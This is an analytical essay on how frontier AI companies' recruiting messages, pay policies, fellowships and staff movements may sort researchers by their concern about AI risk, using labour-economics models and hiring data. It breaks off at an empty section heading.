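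Roy's rule also shows how much sorting a mild preference can produce. Suppose half of all researchers are concerned and each researcher has offers from companies A and B. Concerned researchers value working at A as much as an extra 3 per cent of pay, and unconcerned researchers feel the same about B. The 3 per cent comes from the median American partisan in Chinoy and Koenen's survey. The offers also differ in salary, location, team and other respects, and the net value of these differences varies from person to person around zero. If the standard deviation of that value is 30 per cent of pay, company A ends up 54 per cent concerned and company B 46 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, the split is 62 to 38, and if it is 3 per cent, 84 to 16.

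The same preference can have almost no effect on sorting or a very large one, depending on how similar the rival offers are in other ways. Beliefs matter more when companies match each other's salaries and work on similar models in the same city, and less when a bidding war for a researcher widens the differences in pay.

Real preferences also vary. Chinoy and Koenen found that a quarter of Democrats would give up more than 6 per cent of their salary for a job whose advertisement emphasised liberal values, and a quarter of Republicans would give up more than 6.9 per cent to avoid one. But many people on both sides cared more about the money, and took jobs among their political opponents. In a simple model that used the full range of preferences in the survey, this overlap kept segregation from escalating, and the model produced about as much segregation as the researchers saw in actual workplaces.

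*Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, a field experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List with more than 1,100 job seekers, gives some idea of how large an applying multiplier might be. It found that advertising work as socially oriented raised the number of applicants by 25 per cent, about as much as a 36 per cent pay rise would have done. The multiplier depends on who the extra applicants are. Suppose 100 people would have applied anyway, 30 of them concerned about the cause. If all 25 extra applicants are concerned too, there are now 55 concerned applicants and 70 unconcerned ones, and the multiplier is 1.8. If only 30 per cent of the extra applicants are concerned, as in the original group, the multiplier is 1. The multiplier of 2 at the safety-minded company is therefore a little more than an appeal of this size could produce, unless the appeal also put some unconcerned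 people off.

### Matching workers to missions

Applicants who share an employer's cause may also work harder, which gives the employer a reason to want them. Besley and Ghatak model this in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, with schools, hospitals and charities in mind, though they count some commercial firms too. Each employer has a mission and hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort is measured as the probability of success. The worker dislikes effort and the employer cannot observe it, so the employer offers a bonus for success. A worker who shares the mission also gets more satisfaction from success than one with a different mission. The worker's effort equals the bonus plus this satisfaction. If workers have poor alternatives elsewhere, the best bonus for the employer is half the difference between the value it places on success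 and the worker's satisfaction from it.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer, 0.3 to a worker who shares the mission and 0.1 to one who does not. The worker who shares the mission gets a bonus of 0.15 and succeeds 45 per cent of the time, while the other gets a larger bonus of 0.25 but succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. Counting the worker's satisfaction and cost of effort, employer and worker are each about 65 per cent better off when they share a mission than when they do not. So if two hospitals with different missions each employ a doctor committed to the other's mission, both hospitals and both doctors gain by swapping. Besley and Ghatak prove that the only stable arrangement matches employers with workers who share their mission.

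The size of the preference makes no difference to this result. If sharing the mission were worth 0.30 to a worker and not sharing it 0.29, workers would still sort completely, because nothing else distinguishes the jobs. Besley and Ghatak describe their matching as an idealised benchmark without search costs. Their model also assumes equal numbers of employers and workers of each type, which need not be true of AI. If half of researchers were concerned but only a fifth of the jobs were at companies with a reputation for safety, many concerned researchers would have to work elsewhere or leave the field.

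In Besley and Ghatak's account, an employer with a mission must raise its bonuses when workers have good offers from profit-seeking firms, though it still saves an amount equal to the satisfaction its workers get from the mission. A shared cause therefore remains an advantage in a rich market, but it won't keep people on its own. Sorting also makes it harder to change the mission, because staff who came for the old one lose motivation and effort falls until new people replace them. They use this to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovations that look worthwhile on financial grounds.

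Concern about AI is partly a belief about facts, though, and workers may sort by belief even if they care only about money. *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2001) describes a company whose future depends on whether type A or type B projects turn out to be right. Employees choose which type to develop, the manager decides which projects go ahead, and an employee whose project succeeds gets part of the revenue. Someone who believes in A expects to get more projects approved, and so to earn more, under a manager who also believes in A. Such people join that manager's firm, so its staff end up sharing the manager's beliefs. The paper's example is a software product manager who thinks the internet is a fad and works for a chief executive who is certain it is the future.

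In Van den Steen's model, people know that others disagree with them but don't change their minds because of it. That is a strong assumption for researchers who read one another's papers, although public arguments about AI risk have gone on for years without agreement. If the model is roughly right, a researcher who wants to use a company's computing power for safety experiments has a practical reason to prefer leaders who think the experiments matter, apart from any sympathy with the company's mission.

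### What the odds model leaves out

The odds model assumes that people keep the views they arrived with. Harrison and Carroll (2021), in *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, use computer simulations that combine hiring, socialisation and turnover. They find that entry and exit play a central part in shaping an organisation's culture, with some results that one would not expect from studying socialisation alone. Adding a little socialisation to the odds model gives an example. If unconcerned staff become concerned at a yearly rate of 0.10 and the other figures in the table stay the same, socialisation raises the concerned share from 72 to 83 per cent at 5 per cent growth. At 152 per cent growth it raises the share only from 59 to 62 per cent, because most people have not been there long enough for colleagues to change their minds. Growth thus weakens the effect of slow socialisation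 much as it weakens the effect of departures, but it would not weaken the effect of a change of mind in a recruit's first few weeks.

The model also assumes that the pool never changes, which is reasonable for a large industry but doubtful for a few companies competing for the same specialists. Suppose there are only 1,000 qualified researchers, 300 of them concerned, and the safety-minded company employs 300 people, 182 of them (61 per cent) concerned. That leaves 118 concerned researchers among the other 700, or 17 per cent. A rival that hired at random from those 700 would have a smaller share of concerned staff than the company known for speed, without having discouraged anyone. Moves between the two companies widen the gap by raising one company's share of concerned staff and lowering the other's. If each has 100 staff, half of them concerned, and ten concerned people at one swap places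 with ten unconcerned people at the other, the shares become 60 and 40 per cent.

The model also leaves out Schneider's cycle, in which the mix of recruits depends on who already works there. Suppose that every 1 per cent rise in the odds among staff raises the odds among the next recruits by half a per cent. Each round of hiring then adds to the sorting by less than the one before, and the initial multiplier on the odds ends up squared. A company that would have been 58 per cent concerned ends up 66 per cent concerned. If the odds among recruits rose by 0.9 per cent instead, it would end up 96 per cent concerned. At 1 per cent or more, the sorting would grow without limit, which does not fit the steady American figures for party.

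Finally, the model counts every employee equally, whereas a few senior people decide what a company builds. A later model in Van den Steen's *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (2010) predicts that shared beliefs will be stronger among more important employees, and in older and more successful firms whose managers have strong convictions. A company could therefore have a research staff with fairly mixed beliefs and leaders whose beliefs are much more uniform.

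## What do AI companies promise recruits, and whom does that draw?

The most likely source of the applying multiplier in the odds model is the employer brand, the reputation a company has among potential recruits, whether or not the company intended it. Oh and colleagues found that attraction did more than hiring or leaving to make organisations differ from one another, so a company's brand may affect who works there more than its interviews do. Companies shape part of this reputation through careers pages, job advertisements and their leaders' essays, which anyone can compare across the frontier labs.

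### What each company offers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023, use very similar headings on their careers pages. OpenAI's is *Develop safe, beneficial AI systems*, Google DeepMind's is *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity* and xAI's is *Build AI that advances humanity*. A promise they all make may put off people who believe none of them, but any sorting between the companies has to come from what each one adds to it.

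Anthropic adds safety to its pitch. The company calls itself "safety-first" on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, and says it wants developers to compete to build the safest systems, a contest it calls a race to the top. It asks staff to "hold light and shade", meaning to keep both the risks and the benefits of AI in mind. An older version of the page, *Join the team making AI safe*, made a narrower appeal, describing a team that "collectively forecasts the impact and tractability of research ideas". Impact and tractability are stock terms in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and whose members came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Someone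 who did not think AI especially dangerous might have felt out of place responding to the old heading, but would not with the new one.

Anthropic's donation match may sort recruits better than any slogan. The company matches employees' donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. The match is worth an extra 25 per cent of the grant, in money for charity, to someone who already planned to give that much away, and nothing to someone who planned to keep everything. The same offer therefore gives a more generous candidate more reason to accept. Generosity does not imply fear of AI, but the two often go together in effective altruism.

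Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a longer case in public essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to try to show that a careful company can succeed commercially. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls facing the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and answers that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build the technology. This gives a reader who fears AI and has an offer from Anthropic a reason to accept, since joining a careful company would achieve nothing if the risk were fixed.

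OpenAI's distinctive promise is artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits everyone. Most people who use the term mean AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. The values on OpenAI's careers page include "Humanity first", "Feel the AGI" and "Ship joy". OpenAI acknowledges that AGI could do harm as well as good, but says its technology reflects "an internal culture of optimism for the future". The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, also recruits staff by appealing to AGI that benefits all of humanity. In March 2026 it set a goal of investing at least $1 billion over the following year in areas that include curing diseases. Anthropic and OpenAI sound more alike than their reputations suggest. They differ mostly in emphasis, with Anthropic asking its staff to think about what could go wrong and OpenAI asking them to enjoy releasing products.

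Meta's appeal is more practical. In a memo of 30 June 2025, published by Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg told staff that a small, "talent-dense" group would pursue "personal superintelligence for everyone", meaning AI that far surpasses people. He argued that Meta could build much more computing capacity than smaller labs and had more experience with products that reach billions of people. AI News quotes him as saying that having the most computing power per researcher also helps in "attracting the best people". A small group of recruits could also expect very high pay, with some packages reportedly above $100 million over several years (Fortune, 2025), though Zuckerberg has said that many of the reported details were inaccurate. A commentator in Fortune (2025) thought the mission "strangely small" beside those of his rivals, because he seemed to imagine superintelligence as a pair of smart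 glasses.

Money and computing power appeal to researchers whatever they think about the risk of AI catastrophe. Meta's offer should therefore draw people with fairly mixed views, except those who would refuse to work there at any salary.

xAI offers speed. It promises "ambitious goals, fast execution" and describes a team driven by curiosity, commitment and a strong sense of urgency. In xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advertisement from June for a post in Palo Alto paying between $324,000 and $396,000, the company describes a small team with a flat structure and stresses work ethic. It mentions safety neither there nor on its careers page. The omission may repel concerned applicants more than any statement about speed, because every other company in the comparison at least uses the word "safe" or "responsibly".

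Researchers are a shrinking part of the audience for these promises. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted the open roles at the leading labs in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, and 28 per cent at OpenAI, up from 18 per cent. Research made up 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. These are shares of listings, not staff, since one listing may lead to ten hires or none. But they do mean that a reputation for safety now reaches salespeople as well as people who study how models fail. A company-wide survey could therefore find the average outlook changing even if researchers' views stayed much the same.

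### How DeepMind changed after people had joined

Google DeepMind used to promise recruits the chance to do science. It made its name with AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and then with AlphaFold, and academics went there to do long-term research without much commercial pressure. Google organised the lab more tightly around Gemini, its main family of AI models and products, as it tried to catch up with OpenAI after ChatGPT. A former engineer told Nolan, for the article on DeepMind's losses, that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab", and that "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

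In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also tightened its publishing rules, adding a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or give valuable techniques to competitors. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. Six months is a long delay for a scientist, because a rival may publish the same result first.

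The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had also reassigned most of the original AlphaFold paper's authors during the preceding year. Some went to Gemini projects, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The moves show that researchers had less say over what they worked on than they may have expected, but not that DeepMind had given up on science, since the jobs outside Gemini were scientific. In August DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a Nobel Prize-winning scientist, handed daily control to the chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became chairman of the lab and Alphabet's chief scientist.

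DeepMind's careers page now combines the old appeal with the new one. It describes the company's work on proteins, malaria, battery materials and weather forecasting, then Gemini and the image and video generators, and calls DeepMind "the engine room for pioneering AI innovation at Google". In an undated advertisement for a language researcher, DeepMind still promises a culture where "long-term ambitious research can flourish". One version of the careers page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, carries a notice that its vacancies are moving to Google's general careers site. Applicants today can see that the job involves products, which applicants in 2018 could not have known.

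Schneider's theory that a firm's character follows from its people does not easily explain the change at DeepMind. Its researchers had chosen open-ended science and did not become keener on products, but their owner faced a new competitor and changed what it wanted from them. The theory is better at predicting what should happen next, as people who preferred the old DeepMind leave and applicants who like the new one replace them. DeepMind's staff grows by 27 per cent a year. If about a tenth also leave each year, only about a quarter of today's researchers would have joined before 2023, and the former engineer's complaint may already be a minority view.

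It is hard to say how much the change in identity contributed to departures. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, which tracks the movement of technical staff, told Nolan that DeepMind's position in the talent market worsened as it tightened its publication rules. But its rivals were also raising their offers in the same period, which makes the effect of the rules difficult to separate from the effect of money. The five current and former employees whom Nolan interviewed about the departures gave as reasons cash, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Economists have tried to put a price on the freedom to publish.

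### Do such messages change who applies?

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Scott Stern (2004) surveyed biologists who were looking for jobs after postdoctoral research. He compared the offers each person received and found that employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own work paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. Comparing offers made to different people can hide this gap, because the best scientists get both more freedom and more money.

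If the same discount applied to an AI lab, a lab that stopped its researchers from publishing would have to raise pay by between 25 and 33 per cent to make an average recruit as well off as before. Existing staff might need more, since people who chose an employer for its openness presumably value it more than the average recruit does. But Stern studied biologists on ordinary salaries more than twenty years ago. A researcher might give up $20,000 of a $100,000 salary to publish and still refuse to give up $2 million of a $10 million package.

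In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), Vanessa Burbano ran experiments in which she acted as an employer on two online marketplaces for freelance work. She told some workers, chosen at random, about the employer's social responsibility. On one of the sites, Elance, these workers asked for 44 per cent less for the same job than workers who had not received the message. Because she assigned the message at random, it almost certainly caused the difference. The jobs were short, though, and accepting less pay for a short job is a much smaller commitment than choosing an employer for several years.

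Both results concern wages, and people who accept lower wages need not think differently from those who don't. Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues (2020) studied who applies for a job in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* The government of Zambia was recruiting for a new community health post in 48 rural districts. In some districts, chosen at random, recruitment posters stressed the chance of a career in the health service, and in the others they stressed service to the community. The pay was the same. The career posters drew applicants who were, on average, less motivated to help others, but there was no such difference among the most able applicants. The government hired from that group, and the recruits from the career districts made 29 per cent more home visits than the others. Child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25 per cent relative to the other districts.

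Frontier labs are also highly selective, so a change in their message might alter the average applicant a great deal but the average recruit hardly at all, if the strongest candidates would have applied anyway. It might instead change recruits more than applicants, because strong candidates have the most offers and so are freest to act on their beliefs.

If AI researchers valued a company's reputation as highly as Stern's biologists valued publishing, at 20 per cent of pay, it would make a real difference to sorting. In the earlier Roy example, where rival offers varied in other ways by 30 per cent of pay, a preference worth 3 per cent produced a split of 54 to 46 between two companies. If concerned researchers valued one company's reputation for safety at 20 per cent of pay, and unconcerned researchers valued the other's reputation for speed as highly, the split would be about 75 to 25.

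No one knows whether AI companies' promises draw people with particular beliefs about AI. No frontier lab has published figures on what its applicants believe about AI or what pay they turned down, and no published experiment has varied a lab's recruiting message. The direct evidence is what a few people have said about their own choices and what employers say about their recruits.

*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei, the most prominent of these witnesses, asks recruits who came because of some responsible practice to explain this to the companies they rejected. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined for such a reason. He has an incentive to believe this, and new employees have an incentive to tell their chief executive that they came for the mission. He also says little about the candidates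 who chose a rival, whose reasons would be just as informative. Still, he has probably heard this explanation from some recruits, since he routinely asks them to repeat it to rivals.

If the routine worked, it would reduce sorting. Amodei told a conference in 2024 that after hearing the explanation five times, a rival "gets really sick of it" and ends up with a team doing the same thing. Anthropic would then lose one of its advantages with applicants concerned about safety. A race to the top requires that loss, so a company with a safety brand can keep its distinctive appeal only by staying ahead of the rivals it persuades.

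Two cases show that some people do choose this way, but not how common this is. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith had written at length there about AI systems that seek power, and so arrived already concerned about the risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had joined that year for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI.

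The money has since made recruits' motives harder to judge. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, Fore reports. Even before that, Amodei had questioned whether newer staff were joining for the right reasons, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026). Every Anthropic candidate has a culture interview, and people familiar with the process told Axios that it includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The question is meant to screen out people who applied for the money. It probably catches candidates who have not thought about the mission at all, but those who want the shares and have read about the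 question know what to answer.

### Who stays away

A brand also affects people who never apply, including some of those most worried about AI. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety researchers should not work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Ellen thinks that methods for inspecting and controlling models help companies turn them into products, and that research into dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build those capabilities. Ellen adds that competition may lead managers to assign staff to work they never agreed to do. These arguments rest on Ellen's doubt that anyone can invent general ways to contain AI systems as fast as other engineers make those systems larger and connect them to more of the world.

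Ellen's last argument is that looking serious about safety makes it easier for a company to hire idealistic people to make its models more capable. If that is right, part of a safety researcher's value to the company is in attracting these recruits, and this would be true even if the research itself were useless.

A representative of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and lists jobs at AI companies, replied to Ellen that working at a lab could be the best step for some of the charity's readers, even outside safety roles. Another commenter argued that if a concerned person refused a job, somebody else would take it and would probably care less about safety. In the commenter's view, colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a persuasive minority can shift a company, and without that minority the others would go unchallenged. The commenter also thought that a worried engineer working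 on capabilities might have more influence than a safety specialist, because colleagues expect the specialist to worry.

These replies are strongest as advice to one person. If only three in ten qualified people are concerned, an employer that loses a concerned candidate will usually hire someone who is not. Ellen was proposing that a whole community stop recommending these jobs and say publicly that the companies have not kept their side of the bargain. That could damage the companies' reputations, which no single refusal can do. It is less clear that it would slow the companies down, since Meta has shown how far money can replace a mission in attracting staff. The disagreement therefore depends on how much a few hundred concerned employees can change from inside, and there is little evidence on that.

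Refusals to join matter when interpreting the views of lab staff, even if the refusals are mistaken. In the odds model, the safety-minded company ended up with 61 per cent concerned staff. If a third of the concerned people who would have joined had accepted Ellen's argument, the figure would have been about 51 per cent. The people who refused would also differ from those who joined in thinking that joining does harm, so the company selects on that belief as well as on concern about risk. Its researchers might give high estimates of the risk of catastrophe and still agree, almost unanimously, that somebody careful should build the technology, because nearly everyone who disagreed with the second point stayed outside.

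Anthropic has this problem more than its rivals because the people it repels have so much in common with those it wants to hire. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than a hundred people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI without human direction.

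Others stay away for the opposite reason, because they find talk of AGI unserious. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work at Google, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that warnings of catastrophe and promises of abundance both exaggerate the importance of the same products. Someone who agrees is unlikely to apply to a company that lists "Feel the AGI" among its values. The effect should differ by company, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI do not mention AGI on their careers pages. DeepMind's page, which describes work on malaria and weather forecasts, could appeal to a sceptic. Sceptics may also object less to Meta, where Yann LeCun openly shared their doubts about catastrophe.

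Company records don't include people who never apply, so nobody can use them to count either group. Only surveys of researchers outside the companies can measure these people's views.

### Referrals and training programmes

Employers screen many candidates for safety jobs through a small circle of trusted colleagues before interviewing them. MATS Research, which runs a mentoring fellowship for newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field in the last quarter of 2025. They described a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. An organisation that cannot spare anyone for training has to hire people who need little of it, and it cannot risk a bad hire. The interviewees therefore gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, than to credentials, interviews or publications. University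 references counted for little because, as one interviewee apparently put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Fellowships exist partly to produce such references. Over about three months, a mentor sees how a fellow chooses problems, writes and works alone, and can then vouch for the fellow to friends at a company. MATS Research has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter, and it presents its report as a synthesis of impressions. The interviewees also included think tanks, charities and government bodies, so the findings are not only about frontier labs. But the reasoning makes sense for any employer with many applicants and few supervisors.

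A filter like this can sort people by belief even if nobody doing the hiring considers belief. A person has to take AI risk fairly seriously to spend three months on a safety fellowship. Suppose that 30 per cent of qualified researchers are concerned about AI risk, but 90 per cent of a fellowship's graduates are. If a company filled half its safety posts from the fellowship and half from the general pool, 60 per cent of its safety team would be concerned, though its interviewers had judged only skill and never asked about opinions.

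Personal referrals work in a similar way, because people recommend those they know from their old university, their last employer or the online forums they read. The AI safety field is small enough that these connections can be traced by name. MATS Research thanks Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as one of the donors without whom it could not run its coming programmes. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic.

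Fellowships lead mainly to safety research. According to MATS Research, frontier companies usually have their own engineers build safety methods into products, because they already know the systems. Fellows have a better chance of being hired for research, particularly if they have a special skill, such as testing language models, or "strong mission alignment". Engineers and salespeople arrive by other routes, and that alone can make a safety team far more concerned about AI risk than the rest of the company.

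Some companies also recruit people from outside machine learning. Anthropic says that about half its technical staff had no earlier experience in the field, and it advises applicants to put independent research or a thoughtful blog post at the top of their CV. OpenAI runs a six-month residency for researchers and engineers from other fields. People recruited in these ways have different training but may still share an outlook. A physicist who writes a blog post about AI in the evenings has probably been reading people who are worried or excited about it. At xAI, technical staff evaluate applications themselves, without recruiters. This gives existing staff an early say in who joins, which is how Schneider expected a founder's taste to persist.

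Recruits also hear things through their networks that a company cannot control. A mentor who has friends at a company knows whether its safety team gets the computing power it was promised, and a fellow is likely to believe the mentor over the company. Anthropic probably appealed more to the people it wanted while the safety community regarded it as an ally. Now that some prominent members of the community see it as a threat, mentors may advise their best fellows to go elsewhere, and Anthropic could attract fewer concerned recruits even if it tells applicants the same things as before.

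## Who moves between AI companies, and why?

Researchers' moves between AI companies are better evidence of what they want than the reasons they give a new employer, because a researcher who moves has compared the two companies and acted on the comparison. The newest figures come from an August 2026 analysis by Zeki Data, reported by Nolan. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people at ten companies. They included research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", but not managers, executives, interns or non-technical employees. The analysis's main measure is how many people join a company for each one who leaves.

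| Company | Arrivals per departure | Period | Headcount growth a year | Share of DeepMind's leavers, past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | not reported | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 | 27% | – |

The first three ratios cover a whole year, but DeepMind's covers a single later quarter, which had not ended when Zeki compiled its data in August. The four numbers are therefore not directly comparable. That summer was also unusually bad for DeepMind. Within a day of each other in June, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, left for OpenAI. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found a start-up called Discovery Loop.

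A merger may have inflated DeepMind's ratio of about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, exaggerating the later fall to 2. Google announced in April 2023 that it was merging its Brain team with DeepMind, which gave hundreds of people a new employer's name without a change of job. Unless Zeki corrected for this, it will have counted some of them as arrivals. The same problem may affect Zeki's regional figures, in which DeepMind's share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, though a drop that large probably reflects a real loss of position as well. The main gainers in the region were Anthropic and Mistral, a Paris company that has never made safety its selling point.

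### How size and growth distort the ratios

A company can have a high ratio because few people leave or because it is hiring very fast. If its headcount grows at a continuous yearly rate *g* and people leave at a rate *d*, it has to hire at a rate of *g* + *d*, and so

arrivals per departure = (*g* + *d*) ÷ *d* = 1 + *g*/*d*.

If people left Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind at the same rate of 0.10, roughly a tenth of the staff each year, the growth rates in the table would produce ratios of about 10, 8 and 3.4. Growth alone would put the companies in the order that Zeki found, even if their staff liked working there equally.

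It does not account for the whole gap. Applying the formula in reverse to the reported ratios gives yearly departures of about 4 per cent at Anthropic and 14 per cent at OpenAI, if their growth in 2025 was close to their average. For comparison, SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, estimates that about 9 per cent of engineers at twelve large technology companies leave each year.

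Even the 4 per cent figure may make Anthropic look better at keeping staff than it is, because people who have just changed jobs seldom change again within months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been there for about nine months. Growth of 152 per cent a year with 4 per cent departures would give a median of between eight and nine months. This agreement only weakly supports his estimate, since Kedrosky also worked from the company's age and growth. But if he is roughly right, more than half of Anthropic's staff have yet to reach the point at which people usually start looking for another job.

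Ratios of moves between two particular companies are even easier to misread. Suppose an established lab has 4,000 engineers, a new one has 500, and a tenth of each lab's engineers leave every year, which is 400 people and 50. Each lab accounts for one in twenty of the openings that these engineers could fill. If everyone who leaves picks an opening at random, an average of 20 engineers a year go from the established lab to the new one, and 2.5 go the other way. The flow is 8 to 1 in the new lab's favour, although the engineers have no preference between the two.

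If people chose at random, the flow ratio between two companies would equal one company's arrivals per departure divided by the other's, which is 12 ÷ 1.5 in the example. Zeki's 2025 figures are 22 for Anthropic and 5.7 for OpenAI, so about four people should have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who moved back, even if nobody leaving OpenAI particularly preferred Anthropic. This baseline still reflects some preference, because contented staff are one reason for a low departure rate. It adjusts only for the number of openings and the number of people leaving.

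### The 2025 figures

The most widely quoted numbers date from May 2025, when SignalFire (2025) reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. It also reported that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta.

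SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles, which people write and update themselves. It published ratios without headcounts, so 8 to 1 could mean 80 engineers moving one way and 10 the other, or 8 and 1. It also said part of the flow was to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

How surprising the 11 to 1 flow is depends on which year's ratio is used. Random choice would produce exactly that flow at DeepMind's 2026 ratio of 2, but less than 2 to 1 at its 2023 ratio of 12. At the 2023 ratio, 11 to 1 would be a strong sign that DeepMind's engineers preferred Anthropic. SignalFire's retention analysis covered 2023 and 2024, so the 2023 ratio is the closer match. The merger probably inflated that ratio, though, so the preference was likely real but smaller than 11 to 1 suggests.

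The retention figures correspond to yearly losses of about 11 per cent at Anthropic and 12 per cent at DeepMind, compared with 18 per cent at OpenAI and 20 per cent at Meta. If Anthropic's group numbered 200 people, chance would routinely move its figure by three points, so its lead over DeepMind could easily be chance too. DeepMind's contracts may also have raised its retention figure. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes reports that DeepMind was enforcing clauses that kept some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months, on full pay. A researcher serving out such a clause could easily still list DeepMind as an employer. Meta's figure covers the entire company, including salespeople and others who don't work on AI, because LinkedIn does not list its AI staff separately.

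SignalFire's June 2026 edition has no figures for retention at AI labs or moves between them, so the 8 to 1 ratio dates from when Anthropic was a fraction of its present size. Some people have since gone the other way. *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, lost three important people in two weeks, and that its product lead, Cat Wu, went to OpenAI. Three people are too few to show that the direction has changed.

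According to an article on SignalFire's site in January 2026, candidates accept 95 per cent of Anthropic's job offers. If that is right, very little sorting can happen at the offer stage, and researchers who would have preferred another company must mostly have dropped out earlier or never applied, as the results of Oh and colleagues would suggest.

### Meta's offers and Anthropic's refusal

In 2025 Meta tried to recruit researchers from rival AI companies with very high pay, and Mark Zuckerberg approached some of them himself. That June Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence group. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.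 Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few very senior people had received offers that large.

Within weeks, several OpenAI researchers had accepted offers from Meta. Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June named eleven recruits besides the group's leaders, including seven from OpenAI, two from DeepMind and one from Anthropic. OpenAI's research chief told staff that the company was reconsidering its pay.

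Amodei, by contrast, wrote to all of Anthropic's staff that the company would not respond to individual offers, as he told the *Big Technology* podcast that summer. Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level and does not negotiate it, and he thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick that person. He said that Meta had hired away far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, which he attributed to employees' belief in the mission.

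The memo is consistent with his claim but is weak evidence for it. If OpenAI had twice as many suitable researchers as Anthropic, chance would produce a split of at least seven to one about one time in five. Zuckerberg may also have approached more people at OpenAI.

The people who turned Meta down are more interesting than those who accepted, because their refusals indicate how much staying was worth to them. In Scott Stern's survey, biologists gave up about a fifth of their pay for the freedom to publish. Someone who refuses ten times their salary purely for a mission gives up nine times their salary for it. But Anthropic's staff also held shares in a fast-growing company, and anyone who expected those shares to multiply in value could have refused Meta for financial reasons. By the time of the listing in November 2026, that would have looked like a good decision.

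Amodei's policy was probably sensible whatever his staff's motives. Matching one researcher's outside offer encourages every colleague to get one, and Anthropic may not have had the money in 2025 to match them all. It could afford much more now, since its revenue per employee was $6.6 million by the third quarter of 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Refusing to match offers also gave people who cared most about immediate cash a reason to leave, so those who stayed were on average more attached to the mission or more confident in the shares.

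### Does a reputation for safety explain the moves?

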